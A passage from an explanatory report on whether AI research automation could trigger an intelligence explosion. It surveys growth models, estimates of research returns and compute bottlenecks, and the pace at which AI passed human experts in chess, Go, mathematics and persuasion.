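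If some rough guesses are right, fitting six years of AI progress into one would probably be enough to produce superintelligence in AI research, while fitting in three years might not be. At the recent pace, six years of progress multiplies effective compute by about a million. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might yield a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. Forethought takes this to mean that the gap between each AI and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The AI Futures Project's threshold for superintelligence is twice the gap between the top and median experts, so the AIs would pass it, but only in AI research.

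### The time each turn of the loop takes

The growth equation assumes that feedback is continuous, so every small improvement immediately makes all the AI researchers more productive. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system, test the system and start using it. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He argues that leaving it out makes infinite growth look much easier to achieve than it is.

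Suppose each turn takes three months and squares the efficiency of the software. Starting from 2, efficiency rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after a year. After two years, it has 78 digits. This growth is faster than any exponential, but efficiency is finite on every date because only a finite number of turns have happened and each has added a finite amount. In the corresponding continuous equation, efficiency becomes infinite on a particular day. Continuous equations can also produce faster-than-exponential growth that never becomes infinite, but only in a narrow set of cases. If each turn has a minimum duration, faster-than-exponential growth can never become infinite.

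Efficiency can reach infinity in finite time only if the loop completes infinitely many turns, so the turns have to shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to two years, and efficiency would be infinite by then even if every turn added the same small amount. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so efficiency stays finite on every date however much each turn adds. Yudkowsky's four-year example, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already worked out in 1985, reaches infinity because each turn takes half as long as the one before.

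Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can shrink like this. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out. Better training methods take months to develop, and a single large training run can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A new way of making chips can take decades.

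Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases. Progress would start at its human-driven exponential rate and accelerate as automation shortened the loop. Once the loop couldn't get any shorter, progress would be exponential again, but at a faster rate. It would eventually level off, perhaps well below the highest possible intelligence, for example because the chips or the AI's basic design had reached their limits.

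This correction doesn't rule out a short gap. If each turn doubles efficiency and takes at least a month, software could still become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. Hardly anyone who uses these models expects literal infinity. The practical lesson is to distrust any date at which a curve goes to infinity, and to find out how long each turn takes. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report this.

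### When AI does only part of the research

The models so far start from full automation, which hasn't happened yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff, even if people still do some of the work. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

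- the returns to research, r;
- the elasticity of total research effort to AI capabilities;
- the elasticity of AI capabilities to the efficiency of the algorithms.

In the simple model, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce and therefore research effort, so the last two numbers multiply to 1 and only r matters. When people still do much of the work, better AI may add less to research effort, and progress can fail to accelerate even if r is above 1. The formula also implies that Good's "unquestionably" is wrong, because a machine could take over all AI research and still make slower and slower progress if r is too low.

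Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether AI companies have already passed the threshold. They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

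Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. The score of Anthropic's best public model rose 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and staff surveyed at the company in 2026 reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point. Passing the threshold over the whole period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. However, 9% is an average, and they believe recent points have added more than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues, who cite this calculation, think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

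Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient but can't improve the other. The total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect such spurts because AI will probably be better at some parts of model development than others, especially where it can easily check its results.

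They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so it could accelerate without producing superintelligence. The gains could still spread to other fields later, for instance if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that can learn a new field from very few examples.

Revenue creates further loops, because better AI earns more money to spend on chips and data, which improve AI further. The strengths of these economic loops add to that of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the economic ones 0.4, progress would accelerate even though neither would be enough alone. But chips take time to make, so the economic loops matter less in a takeoff of a few months than in one of several years.

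### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the standard equation, labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

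Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An acceleration can continue only if both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

Suppose AI becomes almost free to run but never learns to do more than 90% of research tasks. If no task can substitute for another, research can become at most ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's objection about slow steps. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the maximum is about 370 times, but progress would still slow down below that limit as ideas got harder to find. If AI instead learns to do more and more tasks but never becomes cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Its AI workforce doesn't grow, so progress also slows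 down as ideas get harder to find.

Efficiency and capability each have their own returns. Both have to be above 1, and the lower one determines long-run progress. Tadepalli estimates returns of about 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli uses METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had 10% of the work left to do, they would have 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two.

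This method assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which is questionable for research. Deciding which experiment to run might take a good researcher 20 minutes and still be harder for an AI than a full day of programming. The high figure for capability is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Tadepalli then ran the model with 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and only the capability condition held in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of runs where efficiency grew fastest, and in none of the fifth where it grew slowest. On this model, AI doing existing research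 tasks at a third of the cost would be stronger evidence for an explosion than AI doing a new kind of research task.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as just a more efficient worker, although such an AI might find research directions that nobody would have thought of.

### How far to trust the equations

These models address different questions, so both could be right. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people do much of the work, and their rough estimate suggests that it doesn't yet. Forethought asks what would happen after full automation, and thinks it somewhat more likely than not that progress would accelerate.

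The models are most useful for checking whether an argument is consistent. They show that ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion, that full automation doesn't guarantee one, and that progress can be very fast for a year even while it is slowing down. Forecasts, unlike these conclusions, depend on the exact numbers, and Forethought describes its simulation as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific figures shouldn't be trusted much. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and that no new kind of AI replaces the current one.

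Another weak point is what A stands for. Ord notes that a model of software efficiency describes an explosion of cheap labour rather than of intelligence. The models could therefore understate the prospects for superintelligence, since automated researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. They could also overstate those prospects, because even unlimited efficiency might not help much in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers.

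The equations also assume that λ and β stay constant, or change in some simple way, across improvements far larger than any in the historical data. Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns could rise or fall later. For example, suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach infinity, though the first three months might look like the start of a curve that does.

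He also warns that the long-run outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, and that measurements of AI progress are noisy. These differences have less effect on the length of the gap. In the earlier example, with a first doubling of 4 months and λ = 0.75, progress eventually shoots upwards if r is 1.1 and flattens out if r is 0.9, but a thousandfold improvement takes about 33 months in the first case and about 53 in the second.

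## What past research data say about diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The mathematical models require estimates of r, the returns to research, and of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. The available data come from years when people did nearly all the research and companies kept buying more chips. A software intelligence explosion would involve AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips, so the historical figures need some adjustment.

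### Estimates of r

To estimate r for a field, researchers divide the growth rate of its software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. Forethought does this very roughly for algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold, and the number of computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. But most programmers never invent an algorithm, and progress varied widely between classes. Nearly half hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

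For fields closer to AI, Forethought uses figures from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

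Of the five estimates, only the one for computer chess is below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. Forethought considers the image recognition estimate the most relevant, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, which spans the threshold.

Counting researchers is also a crude way to measure effort. Language models use a technique from image recognition called residual connections, so a count of language researchers would miss some of the work behind the models' progress. The image-recognition figure measures how efficiently developers can train a system, while models of an intelligence explosion also depend on how efficiently a company can run one.

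Forethought raises the estimates of r for two reasons. Adding other improvements, such as better scaffolding, to better training methods might double r, and new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Forethought's best guess is then 1 to 4, which it halves to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would be fixed. Nobody has measured either increase. Without them, halving the image-recognition figure for the same reason gives 0.7, and progress would slow down.

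A field can have a high r even though its problems keep getting harder. In Thorstad's figures on chips, transistors increased 33-million-fold, or about 25 doublings, while research increased 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore brought roughly six doublings of transistors. Forethought similarly puts r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips. Thorstad was right that the difficulty rose, but it rose slowly compared with the results. Chip progress still didn't become explosive, because chips couldn't do the research and the industry had to keep hiring people.

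### How fast algorithms have improved

The numerator of the fraction, the growth of software efficiency, is uncertain too. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind produced the estimate of sixfold a year in December 2025. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same training recipe with different amounts of compute, so the differences in ability show the effect of compute alone. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points. The best models of each period also gained 0.30 points a year that their extra compute didn't explain. Better algorithms therefore had the same effect each year as using about six times the compute (10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6).

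The estimate depends heavily on which model family sets the conversion between compute and ability. It is fourfold progress a year with the Llama 2 models and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 models. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also tried following the models with the best algorithms for their size instead of the most capable ones, and got ninefold.

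These differences shrink when converted to r, because r counts doublings, but they still change it noticeably. Cunningham and colleagues' r of about 1 assumes that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grew fourfold while research inputs tripled, r would be about 1.3. Sixfold growth would make it 1.6, and twentyfold growth would make it 2.7.

In late 2026, AI companies began to publish some of what they know about their own progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, though compute may still be the most important resource for research. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable anywhere,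 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

This is good evidence that developers can make rapid progress without enormous training runs. It is weaker evidence about whether a shortage of compute for research would slow a takeoff, because final training runs use only a small share of that compute. A company could train each model with little compute and still need a vast number of chips for the experiments that show how to do so.

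Kaplan's data also show that estimates of progress depend heavily on the measure used. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 149 and GPT-4o 127 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An estimate of r based only on pretraining would not include this gain.

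By contrast, an estimate of r based on OpenAI's pretraining loss this year would be much higher than one based on benchmarks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), improvement in capability scores hasn't sped up as much.

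### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Past progress may also overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of about 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The experimenters extrapolate to about 91 times at the scale of training runs in 2017, when the transformer was introduced.

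Other improvements work at any scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range. It sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

If much of the past gain came from algorithms like the transformer, r measured during a boom in chips overestimates r for a period without one. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

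Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But with only the 2025 amount of compute, the new algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient.

That correction, measured in doublings, lowers r by about a quarter. This is enough to bring the median r in Davidson and Houlden's simulation below 1, from 1.2 to 0.9. The real correction might be smaller or larger, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would show which.

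### When researchers have to wait for chips

Copying automated researchers doesn't give a company more chips for experiments. The researchers can choose experiments more carefully and waste less compute, but if progress needs experiments as well as ideas, they will eventually spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

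Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 today. The two halves give labour and compute equal weight. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, they are complements, so more of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other.

If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, the formula becomes Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.2)^−5. With a thousand times the labour, L^−0.2 is about 0.25, so progress is about (0.5 + 0.125)^−5, or ten times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 approaches zero, so progress can never be more than 0.5^−5 = 32 times as fast as it is today, however many researchers the company adds.

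The table shows the speed-up for three values of ρ.

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Economists' estimates of the substitution parameter for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would cap it at just under six times. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow again once the speed-up got near the cap.

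Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists usually measured them where the ratio of labour to machinery varied about twofold, but automation could change that ratio a thousandfold or more. They also looked at what happens when a firm gets more workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if a company's typical researchers were all as good as its best one.

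Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones too. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a company learns to train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these don't come to need less compute because each generation of models is larger.

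Forethought replies that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, but it didn't. During that time, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. This makes a strict limit unlikely, but the number of researchers also grew quickly, which could have hidden a milder one.

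Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would have little effect at first and a large one later. Davidson and Houlden's simulation in effect used 0. "Little effect" understates the slowdown, since with a thousand times the labour, progress at −0.2 is only a third as fast as at 0. Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one happening despite the bottleneck at 10% to 40%.

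Even if ρ is 0 and there is no cap, the weight on compute affects how much extra labour speeds up progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With fixed chips, doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and the r measured while both inputs were growing would have to be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, r would have to be above 3. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration once growth in research compute is included, whereas METR estimated 80%.

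### Four companies and two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers, based on how AI companies spend their money. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by buying far more of it per employee, while the ratio should hardly change at a company that needs the two in fixed proportions.

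Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. A σ above 1 means a positive ρ and no cap on the speed-up, while a σ below 1 means a negative ρ and a cap.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The first uses total research compute and gives 2.58, which implies that companies can substitute labour for compute quite easily. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless they got more of these experiments.

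The two results differ because a unit of computing power became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. As computing power got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, which buyers do when a cheaper input can partly replace a more expensive one. But models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace.

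The choice between the two has large consequences. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's only condition for an explosion is that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if β in the growth equation is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. A fixed team of humans could then also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too thin to decide. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The exact fraction doesn't affect σ, but changes in it over time would. The second calculation is especially vulnerable because its main input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and a constant fraction means that this number never changes. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of the wages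 come from job advertisements.

The second version fits the data more closely. Adding training compute also changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct. But the first version has better data, and it would be a mistake to put much weight on either.

### Experiments that could settle it

Companies could learn more by experimenting on their own research. For example, a company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much each improves its algorithms. If the teams with few chips did nearly as well, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. The company could also check how many improvements that work in small training runs still work in large ones, since automated researchers with limited chips would depend on small runs.

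Another experiment would train models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data, to show how much "algorithmic" progress came from better data. If most of it did, and good data remain slow to collect, then a million AI researchers rewriting training code would help less than the forecasting models imply. Only a few companies have enough chips to run these tests at the scale of the best AI models, and those companies have commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

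Outsiders may be able to tell when progress has already sped up. Epoch AI tested a detection method on simulated data, using the capability scale behind the sixfold estimate. When the pace of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace hadn't changed, so a positive result would be little more than a reason to investigate.

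### From AI research to other fields

The last step is from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that excels in nearly every field. Nobody can measure this step directly, because no such researcher exists. The closest evidence is how the abilities of current models correlate.

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI gives each model a single capability score, and on benchmarks with more than 40 results, that score explains about 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than their scores predicted on a programming benchmark and several did worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics in September 2026 but not on software engineering.

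The correlation doesn't show that skill in one field produces skill in another. AI companies try to improve many of their models' abilities at once, so those abilities would rise together even if none helped the others. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and none requires a model to run a laboratory.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI is becoming reliable at many tasks rather than superhuman at a few. If that continues, an AI good enough to take over AI research would already be good at most other things, so the remaining step to superintelligence would be short. But AI research would also be automated later than predicted by forecasters who expect an AI specialized in research to come first.

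A superhuman AI researcher would need to invent a system that can learn biology, but wouldn't need to know much biology itself. How hard this is depends on how much data learning requires. Today's models use far more than people do. A person who took in ten tokens a second for eight hours a day would get through about two billion in 20 years, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 20 trillion in the earlier example of a training run. The comparison is loose, because people also learn from sight and touch and start with a brain shaped by evolution, but it does suggest that better algorithms could learn a field from far less data than current models need. Finding such algorithms is the kind of work a superhuman AI researcher would do.

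Even today's methods may be enough for some fields. An AI can practise mathematics and programming against automatic checkers, and it can practise parts of engineering in simulators. It can also learn from the enormous written records in law and history, although it can't easily check whether its legal argument would have persuaded a judge.

Slow experiments in biology and medicine are less of an obstacle to superintelligence than they seem, because an AI only has to outperform human biologists, who have to wait for the same experiments. It could do so by drawing better conclusions from published results and choosing better experiments to run next.

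An AI would be at a disadvantage where experts know things that nobody has written down, such as how a cell culture looks just before it fails, or which step of a published method never works as described. To learn these things, it would need robots, cameras in laboratories, or human colleagues willing to explain them. Such data accumulate only as fast as people and machines do physical work.

Physical experiments matter much more under DeepMind's stricter definition, because the AI might have only a tenth of the time the human experts get. A clinical trial can take years, and a study of ageing can take decades. An AI could run many trials at once and simulate parts of others. But to learn in one year what a drug does to people over ten years, it would have to find an early sign that reliably predicts the later effects, and confirming that the sign is reliable could itself take ten years.

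## How fast AI has passed the human range in particular fields

AI has passed the best people in several fields. The history of each shows how long AI took to go from amateur level to matching the best people, and then to clearly surpassing them. In games, "clearly surpassing" can mean winning about ten games for every one lost, which is a lead of 400 points on the chess rating scale. Mathematics and persuasion have no such scale, so dating AI's progress in them is a matter of judgement.

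| Field | Amateur level | Level with the best people | Clearly beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1984 | 1997 to 2006 | about 2014 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2016 to 2017 | October 2017 |
| Mathematics | 2024 (strong school students) | mid-2026 | autumn 2026, for proving theorems |
| Persuasion in writing | before the end of 2025 | by the end of 2025 | not at human speed |

### Chess and Go

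According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program appeared around 1957 and probably played like a human beginner, with a rating of about 800. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in 1984 had a rating of 1631. That is slightly above an average player's 1500. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show that it was the better player overall. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, while Kasparov had 2851.

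By July 2020, the best chess program had a rating of 3558, nearly 700 points above the highest rating any person has reached. If programs improved at a steady rate after 2006, their lead passed 400 points in about 2014. These dates could be off by several years, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate pools of games.

Chess programs improved no faster after they reached human level than before. They gained about 58 rating points a year between 1984 and 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020. People were still doing the research, and a program that plays better chess doesn't help anyone write the next one.

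Go programs improved slowly for decades and then very quickly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. In January 2016, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional. An expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) then thought that superhuman play was probably "within reach". In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In May 2017, it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. That October, DeepMind revealed AlphaGo Zero, which had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie, a lead of about 360 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

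A change of method explains much of the difference. AlphaGo combined deep learning with search, and AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play. A forecast based on the previous three decades of slow progress would have predicted the next two years poorly.

The length of the gap also depends on where it starts. In both chess and Go, AI took about 30 years to go from amateur level to clearly beyond the best people. Starting from the level of the best people, it took at least eight years in chess and about a year and a half in Go. Forecasters should use the 30-year figure if they define human-level AI by the median person, and the shorter figures if they define it by top experts.

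AI took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level at the computer game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). In image classification, it took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to a separate AI Impacts study (2020).

### Mathematics

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best school students. A year later, several AI models solved five of the six. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, although solving puzzles with known answers didn't necessarily mean AI could do research.

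In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In June, a test called First Proof gave AI models ten research-level math problems. The best model solved six or seven, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain) reported that the models still fell short of leading mathematicians. OpenAI's model from May wasn't public, so the test may not have included the strongest AI.

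Much larger results followed within three months. Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, that in September, 10,000 OpenAI agents found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down. This resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize.

In October, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about colouring the points of a network in which every link has a rule, so that the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. It says that even when some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules, it can be extremely hard to find one that satisfies even a small fraction of them. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone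 result of their own first.

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of setting *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. The hypothesis was that for any method, the work grows by at least some fixed factor greater than 1 with each extra variable. For large enough problems, the new algorithms need less work than any such factor would imply. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input.

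In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

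*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Understanding the proof will take longer. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide, but he notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the guide still rests on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

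The same month, a few hours apart, Anthropic and OpenAI announced proofs of a 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that many experts had seen proving this conjecture as a step towards resolving P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science, which remains open.

In about three to five months, AI therefore went from falling short of leading mathematicians to proving things that none of them had managed. But Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the Riemann proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards the final one, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Most of the results OpenAI published in October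 needed only one prompt, which makes them better evidence of what AI can do alone. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that it solved or made progress on fewer than a tenth of them.

The best AI systems now seem to be better than any individual mathematician at proving precisely stated theorems. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and develop theories that other people can use, and these results are much weaker evidence of how well AI can do either. According to Live Science, mathematics, unlike chess or Go, has problems of unlimited range and depth, so AI can be far better than people at some and unable to solve others.

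### A record that people took back

Progress has been slower in some parts of mathematics, such as the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in whole numbers and fractions. Mathematicians took 18 years to make their last advance, which raised the record rank to 29. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reported that Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31 in August 2026. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported that Claude had beaten the old record in days.

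By mid-October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had ended the lead by finding a curve of rank at least 32. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the curve and its 32 independent solutions. In November, Quanta presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and nobody has settled whether ranks can rise without limit. Although AI searched much faster, people could still match its results.

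### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

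AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

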